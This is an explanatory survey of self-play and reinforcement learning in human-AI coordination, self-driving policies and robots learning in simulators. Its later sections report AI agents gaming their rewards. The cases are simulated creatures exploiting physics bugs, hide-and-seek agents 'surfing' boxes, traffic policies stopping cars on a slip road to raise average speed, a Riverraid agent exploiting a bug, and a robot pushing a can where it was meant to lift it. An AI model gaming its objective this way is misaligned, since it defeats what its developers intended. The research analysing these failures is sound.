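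Zhang, Liang and colleagues returned to Carroll's suggestion about many kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They trained a population of self-play agents across computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with frozen copies of them, again across many kitchens. They tested the new agent with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored higher than five rivals, including FCP and CoMeDi, even though four of the five had trained in those exact kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

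However, training in many environments did not remove arbitrary conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some agents in the population preferred to start clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a simpler foraging game, an agent trained by self-play in many environments scored about half as much as one trained with the new method when both the partner and the environment were unfamiliar. Agents learned general skills from the variety of kitchens and learned to handle either direction from the variety of partners. The test with people included no agent trained on human data, so it cannot show whether such data would have helped further.

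It is also unclear how far tests with artificial partners can replace tests with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found that other-play agents built with different code worked together about as well as agents that differed only in their random seed, but it tested only one game and had no human players. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that FCP did worse when the test partners came from a different procedure than the training partners did. A planned study will check whether rankings among AI agents hold when the partners are people.

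The successes with people come from games with few alternatives and minor consequences for mistakes. An agent that has trained with both clockwise and anticlockwise partners can observe which way a person turns, and a collision wastes only a second or two. This works less well when there are too many alternatives to cover in training, as with the words of a language. It also works badly when the first mismatch can cause serious harm. A car trained with both drivers who keep left and drivers who keep right must still choose the correct side before it meets the first one.

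## Do self-taught driving policies behave like human drivers?

Policies that learn to drive by self-play mostly stay on the road and avoid collisions, but they drive faster than people, squeeze through narrow gaps and give way inconsistently. A small amount of human driving data brings them closer to human behaviour. Extra rewards and penalties can do the same, but only for norms that someone has written down. Almost all the evidence comes from simulation, where no real driver can react to the policy.

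### An experiment that changes only the anchor

Cornelisse and colleagues trained driving policies by self-play with and without a human anchor. Both versions used the same simulator, reward, network and training settings, and both trained for 20 billion steps, so the comparison isolates the effect of the anchor. They call the anchored version *spiced self-play* because it adds a pinch of human data to a large amount of simulated experience.

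Each simulated scene starts from nine seconds of traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. It contains up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and each one's destination is the last recorded position of the real road user. During self-play, one policy controls all of them. The reward depends only on whether each one reaches its destination, collides or leaves the road, not on speed limits, lanes or giving way.

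The anchors are policies trained to imitate the professional drivers who drove Waymo's recording cars, using 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving. These policies drove poorly on their own. The one trained on 30 minutes reached its destination without an incident in only 37% of test scenes, while the self-play policy anchored to it did so in 97%.

In the main test, each policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while the other road users replayed their recorded movements. A collision counted as "at-fault" if the policy's car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The team also tested SMART, a model that learns by imitation. Its strongest version was trained on the full Waymo training set, which contains 52 days of driving.

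| Training | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
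| Imitation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The differences between the three larger anchors are within the margins of error, so more data brought no clear further gain on this measure.

Imitation on the full dataset used 2,500 times as much human driving and still caused more than twice as many at-fault collisions. This comparison is less controlled, because SMART has a different network and learned from about a hundredth as much experience. The result agrees with earlier work at Waymo. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), Yiren Lu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving by combining imitation with reinforcement learning (RL) on a simple reward. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered well. In the hardest situations, adding RL reduced failures by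 more than 38%.

The anchor in Cornelisse's experiment also made collisions less severe. The team estimated how much each impact would change the speed of the policy's car, which is a good predictor of injury. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change exceeds 15 mph. For two cars of equal weight, the team's formula puts the change at 55% of their closing speed, so a 15 mph change means they were closing at about 27 mph. The change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of the 213 at-fault collisions without an anchor and 2.0% of the 62 with one, or about 50 collisions in 10,000 scenes compared with about one.

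### Faster than people

Both kinds of policy learned to reach their destinations, but the unanchored policy kept diverging further from the human clone throughout training, even after it had become good at the task.

The clearest difference is pace. The unanchored policy finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, and the anchored one in 6.4. Cornelisse and colleagues also measured each car's distance from the recorded driver. The average error along the direction of travel was 13.3 metres without an anchor and 5.6 metres with one, while the average sideways error was 2.4 metres without and 1.3 metres with. The unanchored policy therefore took roughly the human route but drove it much faster. In the team's videos, anchored cars keep longer following distances, cut in less and give way more at junctions.

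The unanchored policy drives fast because RL training normally discounts future rewards, here by 1% for every tenth of a second. Reaching the destination after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.68, while reaching it after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.99⁶⁴, or 0.53. The faster drive therefore earns about 30% more, although nobody meant to reward speed. Human drivers want to arrive on time, but usually don't try to arrive as early as physically possible.

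*SPACeR* identifies the same incentive in earlier self-play systems, which reward cars for reaching a goal and then remove them from the scene. It found that an anchored policy no longer needed the goal reward and drove slightly more realistically without it. Some of the difference between self-taught and human driving therefore comes from how developers define the task, and a better definition might reduce it even without human data.

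Cornelisse's unanchored policy scored 0.680 for realism and did worst on the part of the score that covers speed and acceleration. The anchored policy scored 0.725. Cloning more than 30 minutes of driving did not raise that score, which the team attributes to the limited quality of the clones.

These scores need some caution because they reward resemblance to one recording. In an example from *SPACeR*, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while the policy stayed on the road and drove straight on. A person might well have done the same, but the policy's score for following the map was low. When sensor errors make a recorded car appear to collide or leave the road, a policy that copies the apparent mistake scores higher than one that avoids it.

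### What the anchor costs

With the 30-minute anchor, the car collided less often but left the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, which offset much of the gain. It reached its destination without any incident in 96.8% of scenes with the anchor and 96.7% without it. The anchor did more to make failures less dangerous to others than to make them less frequent.

The 10-minute anchor lowered at-fault collisions but raised total collisions from 2.7% of scenes to 3.9%. Subtracting at-fault collisions from the total shows that not-at-fault collisions rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. Replayed cars cannot brake for the policy's car, so they will hit it if it drives more slowly than the car in the recording. Some of these collisions would not happen on a real road, but others may involve driving that real people would also fail to anticipate, and the test cannot separate the two. With the 30-hour anchor,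 the not-at-fault rate was again 0.6%, so a poor clone seems to be a bigger problem than cautious driving.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policies on the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed other paths most often. The at-fault collision rate rose to 4.9% for the unanchored policy and to between 2.1% and 2.8% for policies with at least 30 minutes of human data. The rate for imitation on the full dataset was 2.7%, so the large advantage of anchored self-play over imitation disappeared in the hardest scenes.

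The team then replaced the replayed cars in these scenes with cars that can brake, controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple program that follows the lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The unanchored policy was now at fault for a collision in 3.8% of runs, compared with 2.8%, 3.6% and 2.2% for policies with the 30-minute, 3-hour and 30-hour anchors. The anchor appears to help less when other cars can react, though differences this small are weak evidence with only 200 distinct scenes. Neither test shows how human drivers would respond, because the replayed cars cannot react and the IDM cars are controlled by a program.

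These percentages are much too high to be real crash rates. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an estimate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 75 metres in a nine-second scene, so at the human crash rate it would crash in about one scene in 330,000. The policy with the 30-minute anchor caused a collision in one scene in 143. Unresponsive traffic and recording errors explain part of this gap, but nobody knows how much. The tests can help rank policies, but they cannot show that any policy is safe enough for the road.

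### Weaker and stronger anchors

Spiced self-play grew out of a smaller experiment by Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024). *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* introduced human-regularised proximal policy optimisation (HR-PPO). Like spiced self-play, HR-PPO penalises a self-play policy for deviating from a clone of 30 minutes of human driving, and it puts the clone first in the KL divergence. Their simulator was much slower than the one used for spiced self-play, so they trained on only 200 scenes and for 140 million steps.

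They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes. The table shows how often cars collided and how often they left the road.

| Policy | Collisions with copies of itself | Collisions with replayed humans | Left the road among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 6.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| Clone alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 19.1% |

Replacing the copies with recorded humans added 18 percentage points to the unanchored policy's collision rate and 8 points to the anchored policy's. Here the scenes stayed the same and only the other drivers changed, so the extra collisions come from meeting drivers who behave differently from the policy, as with the self-taught partners in Hanabi and *Overcooked*. As in the later experiment, the anchored car left the road more often.

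Total collisions with replayed humans were far lower in the 2026 study, at 2.0% with a 30-minute anchor. The amount of human data was the same, but the policy had about 140 times as much simulated experience and up to 250 times as many scenes. A little human data is enough only when the policy can practise in many different scenes. With the 30-minute anchor, the policy caused at-fault collisions in 14% of tests when Cornelisse's team used only 10 scenes, compared with 0.7% when they used 50,000.

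*TerraZero* (2026), which trains driving policies without demonstrations, argues that the anchor in HR-PPO ties behaviour to recorded driving and prevents self-play from exploring freely beyond it. The results only partly support this. Anchored policies perform far better than the clones that anchor them, so the penalty leaves them a lot of freedom. When the recorded steering and acceleration were replayed in the 2024 simulator, errors in the data took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. The anchored policy left the road only 2–4% of the time in its training scenes. But Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that it still copied some bad actions and left the road more often as the penalty grew stronger.

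*SPACeR* uses a much stronger anchor. Its reference, CAT-K, is an imitation model with about 3.2 million parameters that takes the whole traffic scene as input. The learner has about 65,000 parameters, and its input covers only the area within 50 metres. The learner's policy is the first argument of the KL penalty, unlike in HR-PPO, and the learner also receives the previously described reward for human-like actions.

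In this study, plain self-play scored 0.710 for realism, HR-PPO 0.716, *SPACeR* 0.741 and CAT-K itself 0.766. For pedestrians and cyclists, who are harder to imitate, self-play scored 0.648, HR-PPO 0.668 and *SPACeR* 0.729. The vehicle scores are not directly comparable with Cornelisse's, because plain self-play scored differently in the two studies.

In further tests, the policy scored 0.70 with the task reward alone. The reward for human-like actions, added alone, gave 0.69, and the KL penalty, added alone, gave 0.73, so the penalty accounted for most of the gain. The size of the reference model mattered little, since a much smaller one with a realism score of only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732. The remaining possible reasons for the advantage over HR-PPO are the reference model's access to the whole scene and the direction of the KL penalty.

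The human data may not have to come from the place where the car will drive. Cornelisse and colleagues cite *Learning to drive in new cities without human demonstrations*, a 2026 paper by Zilin Wang and others, which adapted driving policies to a new city through anchored self-play. The method used only information such as road maps and cars' starting positions from the new city. This could be useful if the two cities share many driving norms, but a policy cannot learn purely local habits from another city's human data.

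### Writing the norms into the reward

Developers can also leave out the anchor and reward following norms directly. The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, the simulator and training system built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. Its reward covers lane-keeping, red lights, stop signs, reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, and not accelerating or braking too sharply. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it.

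GIGAFLOW gives each driver its own random weights for these terms, and each driver can observe only its own weights. One driver may have a large weight on red lights and another almost none, and a few will drive against traffic. The policy therefore learns to cope with other drivers whose behaviour it cannot predict. After training, developers can choose weights that produce cautious driving.

To establish which side of the road to use, this system's map shows the direction of each lane, and the reward encourages drivers to follow it. Cusumano-Towner's team also mirrored the training maps at random, which turns traffic that keeps right into traffic that keeps left. The policy can therefore get the local convention from the map instead of inventing or guessing one, though this works only for conventions that a map can show.

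After driving 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, the policy outperformed the best specialised systems of the time on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In 44,097 scenes based on Waymo recordings, it had 187 collisions (0.4%), and the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. The surrounding cars followed recorded paths, but a version of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled their speed. Because they could brake, this was an easier test of coordination than one with cars that cannot.

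GIGAFLOW's policy did not drive in an especially human way by the usual measure. It scored 0.62 for realism, below the 0.680 of Cornelisse's unanchored policy, which had a much simpler reward. The comparison is loose because Cornelisse's policy trained on Waymo scenes and GIGAFLOW's trained on synthetic maps, but it suggests that a long list of sensible rules is not enough to reproduce how people drive.

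Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that the policy drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The policy achieved this among copies of itself, all set to prioritise safety. The result is good evidence that the copies can coordinate with each other, but we can infer little from it about how they would manage among people.

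*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tried a similar approach on the map of Tartu and reports its full reward function. A driver earns 0.25 for each waypoint and loses C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 50 km/h, a driver with C = 0.1 loses 0.24 for a collision, slightly less than it earns for one waypoint. Training includes these reckless drivers to make the others more robust. About half of all collisions late in training involved a vehicle with C below 0.1.

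The researchers set every weight to its maximum and checked which traffic rules the policy followed. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenarios. In 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road let the other go first. Hiding the line from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scenario. The copies of the policy avoided each other somehow, but not by the rule that a human driver on the main road would rely on.

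The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind the person in 71%, and drove in front of them in 15%. The reward contained no term for giving way to pedestrians.

The policy could break a traffic rule even when the reward included it. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line on red, but each line covered only the lane leading into the junction. The policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others arose because the benchmark defined running a red light differently.

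The researchers could fix the red-light problem by penalising cars for driving through the junction itself. Giving way is harder because they have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way. They suggest combining self-play with human data for norms like this. People can follow a norm, and a clone can copy it, without anyone defining it.

Racing has similar unwritten rules. In 2022 Peter Wurman and colleagues at Sony AI presented Gran Turismo Sophy, which beat top human players in the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Pushing a rival off the track can help a driver win, but racing etiquette forbids it without defining it precisely. The team therefore penalized any collision, running into the back of another car, and other unsporting contact. These penalties cover collisions, which a simulator can detect, but not everything that human racers consider unfair.

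### When a policy scores higher than a human

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, tries to improve on human driving with a written reward. Its first stage trains a policy called DriveRL from a random start, in scenes built from about 920,000 traffic recordings. The reward includes penalties for serious failures and a bonus for reaching a goal. At each step, it also multiplies together six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, rule-following and comfort. A zero on any score makes the product zero, and six scores of 0.9 give only 0.53, so the policy cannot easily offset bad behaviour in one respect by doing well in another.

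DriveRL receives exact information about the road and other traffic, which a real car would not have. In the second stage, DriveZero learns to drive from camera images by copying DriveRL's trajectories instead of human ones. The table compares it with the recorded human driver on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned drives.

| Driver | Overall | No collision | Stays in drivable area | Safe time to collision | Progress |
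|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| DriveZero | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
| DriveZero, extra simulated data | 95.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 |

The best version of DriveZero beat the human driver overall because it made more progress, but the human did better on all three safety measures. Cornelisse's unanchored policy drifted in the same direction. The safety comparison is somewhat unfair to DriveZero because the recorded traffic had already reacted to the human driver. Whether DriveZero's faster driving counts as better depends on how the benchmark weights progress and safety.

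DriveZero is also not pure self-play. By default, DriveRL controls only one car, surrounded by replayed road users and cars that follow simple rules. Its training goals come from where the recorded driver went next, so human behaviour still shapes the situations and routes, although the policy never has to copy a human action.

### Evidence from real roads

Cornelisse et al. and Cusumano-Towner et al. ran their experiments entirely in simulation, and both teams say that performance on real roads is an open question. The Tartu researchers want to put their policy in a real car, but they consider its collision rate too high and its rule-following too inconsistent.

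A real car also has to work from camera images, despite hidden objects and detection errors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* has a camera-based model learn from a self-play policy, then adapts the model to real images. It reports robust driving on benchmarks made from real-world recordings. This suggests that the skill can carry over from simulated to real images, but the benchmarks do not test how people on the road respond to the car.

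Companies have begun using self-play in systems intended for public roads. Xiaomi chose it for the real-world version of DriveRL because replayed and rule-based cars do not respond to the policy as real drivers would. Self-play had brought little benefit in Xiaomi's benchmark tests, where rule-based cars made up much of the traffic.

PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, also trains its SuperDrive system with self-play to practise difficult negotiations with other drivers. The learned policy proposes several possible paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck follows one. A good safety record would therefore be evidence about the whole system, and would not be enough to show that self-play had taught the policy to drive safely among people.

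## What goes wrong when a policy learns only in a simulator?

A policy that learns only in a simulator can score well and still fail in the real world because the simulator may differ from reality or the reward may differ from what the developers wanted. Reinforcement learning (RL) tends to find both kinds of error because it strengthens any behavior that raises the score. Starting from demonstrations makes some errors harder to find, but robots whose training began this way have still learned shortcuts that none of their demonstrations contained.

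### Two faults behind one score

In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. His program scored each creature, copied the best ones with random changes, and repeated. Like RL, evolution can start from random behaviour and keep whatever scores well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened.

Sims scored land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. A real object that tall would also pick up speed as it fell, so the fault was in the score rather than the physics. Some of the swimming creatures, however, exploited an error in the simulator. They shot through the water by twitching small body parts, which would not have given them that speed in real water.

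The two errors add up. Let J(R̂, P̂) be a policy's average score under the programmed reward R̂ in the simulator P̂, and let J(R, P) be its average score under the reward the developers really want, R, in the real world, P. Then

J(R̂, P̂) − J(R, P) = [ J(R̂, P̂) − J(R̂, P) ] + [ J(R̂, P) − J(R, P) ].

The first bracket is the error from the simulator, and the second is the error from the reward. Training uses only J(R̂, P̂), so a policy that benefits from a large error can score as well as a good one.

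Searching through more policies makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and their scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring policy will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million policies, it will look about 4.9 points better. Offline RL has the same problem when it picks the action with the most overestimated value.

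### How trial and error finds a physics bug

Sims's swimmers exploited the program's use of the Euler method to calculate motion. This method treats speed and force as constant during each time step of length Δt. For a weight on a spring that oscillates at ω radians per second, it multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²Δt² every step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow oscillation (ω = 1) gains about 1% in energy over a simulated second. A fast one (ω = 20) gains 4% per step, so after one second it has about 50 times its initial energy. The creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the example shows why rapid twitching was so effective.

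Lehman and colleagues describe a similar bug in a simulator for soft robots. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced tiny bodies whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor.

In a third case, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low forces on the plane and pilot. The highest-scoring programs applied a force that could have killed someone in a real landing. The number was too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

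RL finds such bugs too. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams from scratch by self-play to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. At each moment, the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes and ramps in the simulator.

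After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers later learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them in place. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it was off the ground, and any box it held moved with it.

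Surfing became useful only after the hiders had locked the ramps, so competition helped expose the flaw. The number of games also mattered. If random play finds a trick once in a million games, there will be about 380 chances to reinforce it in 380 million games.

Packt Hub reports two more exploits from the same project. Hiders used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says that agents quite often exploit an environment or physics engine in unintended ways.

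A policy cloned from people moving real boxes would be unlikely to try pushing itself along in mid-air. But Baker and colleagues did not train such a policy, so their experiment cannot show how much demonstrations would have helped.

### When a more capable learner does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the second fault in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training policies on faulty rewards and scoring them on the true ones. They tested nine faulty rewards across an Atari game and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. They also varied how capable the learners were, mainly by making the networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger.

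More capable learners often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some level of capability.

In one traffic task, the true aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge onto the motorway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, as Laidlaw's unpenalised policy did.

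Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and a tenth wants to join. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 17 metres per second. If it stops, nine drive at 20 and one at 0, for an average of 18. The faulty reward, which measures average speed, is therefore higher if the car stops. Stopping saves the other nine cars about 9 seconds per kilometre, but the tenth car never reaches its destination.

The example also suggests why the change can be sudden. Suppose a small network blocks its car clumsily and would average only 16.9 by doing so. It does better by merging. A slightly larger network that averages 17.1 by blocking does better to block, so a tiny gain in skill switches the behaviour from merging to blocking. A developer who had tested only the smaller network would have had no warning of this switch.

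In most cases the true and faulty rewards were strongly correlated, so a reward can look reasonable and still fail when a policy is strongly optimized for it. Not every faulty reward did harm, though. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also scored more points in the normal game because they survived longer. However, some agents exploited both the faulty reward and a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or moving.

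Pan and colleagues did not test whether demonstrations prevent such collapses. Laidlaw's experiments provide some evidence that they can, since penalizing a policy for departing from an anchor policy prevented the collapses.

### From the simulator to the robot

Engineers call the difference between a simulator and the real world the *reality gap*. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists lighting, textures, contact physics and friction among its causes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy may do well in simulation because of modelling errors, and could then endanger a real robot and anyone near it.

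*Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot trained in simulation to carry people and objects. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so some policies learned to push hard against it while setting down their load, which would have tipped over a real wheelchair. The team enlarged the chair's outline in the simulator's collision calculations, and the trained robot then kept clear of the real chair.

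Another remedy is to limit what the policy can command. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a policy that controlled a robotic fish's tail directly and learned to command a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The simulator was reliable only for moderate movements and had no way to penalise the policy for exceeding them. The team instead let the policy adjust only a few settings for a swimming motion, and this version worked on the real fish. They never tried the unrestricted policy on the fish, so the experiment doesn't show how badly it would have failed.

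Some developers replace the physics program with a *learned simulator*, a neural network that predicts what a robot will do next and uses each prediction as input for the following one. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested one for a four-legged robot. Singh trained policies in 33 simulators, including the original developers' version, altered copies of it and new ones trained from scratch, then ran the policies in a separate physics program.

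Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. One of these simulators predicted the test physics one step ahead better than the original simulator did. Singh also trained 18 copies of the original further on data from the test physics. All 18 predicted movements more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. A simulator can therefore become less useful for training even when its accuracy improves by a common measure.

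Part of the reason may be that the recordings Singh had for training new simulators covered only 200 seconds of walking and contained no falls. A network trained without examples of falls has little basis for predicting them, and a policy trained inside it may learn little about avoiding them.

As a safeguard, the original developers trained five predictors and reduced the reward wherever the five disagreed, an approach similar to pessimism in offline RL. Singh found that disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worst but greatly underestimated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. These results come from one robot walking on flat ground, and the final test was also a simulation.

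### What does varying the simulator fix?

*Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, with different values for properties such as friction, weight and sensor noise. Training maximises the policy's average score across these versions, so the policy cannot rely on any one of them being exact. Ideally, the real world falls within the range covered in training.

Suppose a trick scores 10 at one exact level of friction and 0 at any other, while ordinary walking scores 7 at every level. In a simulator with that exact friction, the trick scores higher. Across ten simulators with different levels of friction, including that one, the trick averages 1 and ordinary walking averages 7.

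Varying the simulation doesn't help with an error that every version shares. Baker and colleagues randomised the number of players, the boxes and the walls, but the rule that made surfing possible stayed the same. When they reduced the variety, the agents learned fewer strategies, and in the simplest settings they learned only two, neither of which was surfing. Variety in the scenes had apparently made the agents better at finding the flaw. If a simulated wheelchair is fixed in place in every version, varying its friction would not teach a robot that the chair can tip over.

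Randomisation also has drawbacks. A policy that has to cope with both ice and dry concrete may walk cautiously on both. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, argues more generally that efforts to match simulation to reality can hinder learning by restricting exploration too much.

In practice, randomisation may be only a first step. *ReDex* (2026) trains policies for robot hands with random variation in the objects, the controller and the noise in the sensors and actions. People then correct the real hand by moving individual fingers, and the policy learns from these corrections, which add human data where the simulator is weakest.

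### Why self-taught robots walk strangely

A reward for moving forward without falling doesn't specify how the robot should move. Stamping, shaking and dragging a leg may all earn as much as a normal walk. People and animals avoid such movements because they are tiring or painful, but a simulated robot feels neither effort nor pain, and its motors do not wear out. RL that starts from random movements settles on a way of moving that earns a high reward, and most of these look nothing like an animal walking.

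Developers can add penalties for jerky motion, high forces and wasted energy but, as with driving, they have to anticipate each problem and balance the penalties against each other.

*Adversarial motion priors*, which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021, use recorded movement instead. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at pairs of consecutive moments. It learns to output 1 when a pair comes from the recordings and −1 when it comes from the policy. The policy receives a style reward of

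max( 0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)² ),

where D is the discriminator's output. The reward is 1 when the movement looks recorded (D = 1), 0.75 when the discriminator is undecided (D = 0), and 0 when it looks artificial (D = −1). The developers add this to the reward for the task, and the two networks continue to train together.

The discriminator compares body positions and movements, not motor commands, so the recordings can come from a person or an animal if the developers fit the movements to the robot's body. In 2022 Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues trained a four-legged robot using a few seconds of motion recorded from a German shepherd. The robot learned without a complicated hand-written reward, and its energy-efficient gaits also worked on the real machine.

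This is a useful compromise between the two training routes. The task reward still determines where the robot goes, while the recordings influence how it moves. Imitating natural movement may also keep a policy from exploiting bugs like the one that rewarded twitching, because real animals' movements don't depend on a simulator's arithmetic. But a robot that moves naturally can still be unsafe, for example if it walks into someone.

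### Robots that practise after demonstrations

Robots that handle objects often learn first from demonstrations. Many use a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. The model learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then improved by practising on real robots.

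The training method, RECAP, works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with a person ready to take over and correct it.
2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. The developers use these predictions to mark which recorded actions did better than expected. They mark all human corrections as good.
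5. The policy trains on all the data, with the marks as an extra input. The developers then run it with that input set to "positive".

Suppose the robot picks up a shirt by the sleeve 60% of the time and by the collar 40% of the time. If half of the sleeve grips and 90% of the collar grips earn a positive mark, the new policy uses the collar with probability 0.36/(0.30 + 0.36), or about 55%. The method mainly changes how often the robot does things that are already in its data. New behaviour can come only from random variation in the robot's attempts or from human corrections.

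Each round starts from the original pretrained model instead of the latest one, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. Because the practice happens on real robots, the policy cannot learn to exploit a simulator.

The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at making espresso, assembling boxes, and folding T-shirts and shorts, but it did not reach that rate when folding more varied laundry. On espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a test where the earlier policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, the policy succeeded 97% of the time after practice.

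These results measure success and speed. Spilling coffee counted as a failure, so the success rate accounts for some kinds of damage, but neither measure covers how hard the robot pushed or whether it nearly hit anyone. The reward also subtracts a point for each step, which encourages speed, as discounting did for self-taught cars.

### A shortcut that nobody demonstrated

*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) instead took a VLA model trained on demonstrations and had it practice in simulation, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The team removed the usual KL penalty, partly because it might limit exploration. The table gives success rates. LIBERO and RoboTwin are sets of simulated tasks for robot arms.

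| Test | Imitation only | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all demonstrations | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, five tasks, no demonstrations | 0% | 0% |
| Real robots, four tasks | 17.5% | 38.5% |

Reinforcement learning reduced the need for demonstrations but did not remove it. Without any demonstrations of the task, the model never succeeded, so it never received a reward to learn from. Simulated practice more than doubled success on real robots, though they still failed in more than half of their attempts.

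In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping, lifting and putting down the can. After RL, the policy pushed the can across the table instead, a shortcut the team calls *pushcut*. The reward depended only on the result, so it was the same for pushing and lifting.

This is consistent with the finding that RL with success-or-failure rewards stays close to its starting point, because that finding concerns the closest policy among those that succeed fully, and here the demonstrated method often failed. Before RL, the policy completed this task only 28% of the time. Suppose it grasps in 99% of attempts and succeeds in 30% of those, and pushes in the other 1% and succeeds in 90% of those. Even with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, the policy would then push about 80% of the time after RL. At λ = 0.5, it would push only 3% of the time.

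Pushing may be a sensible way to move a can, but it would be a bad way to move a full cup or something near the edge of a table, and a reward that checks only the final position might not reflect the difference. The demonstrations in RoboTwin come from scripts, not people, so the shortcut is evidence that a policy trained with RL can abandon a demonstrated method, but not that it abandons human norms.

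The simulator may have distorted some of these results. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that RoboTwin sometimes ejects objects that a robot has placed correctly. In one case, a can that the robot had put in a basket accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single simulation step. The physics program had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall and pushed the two apart.

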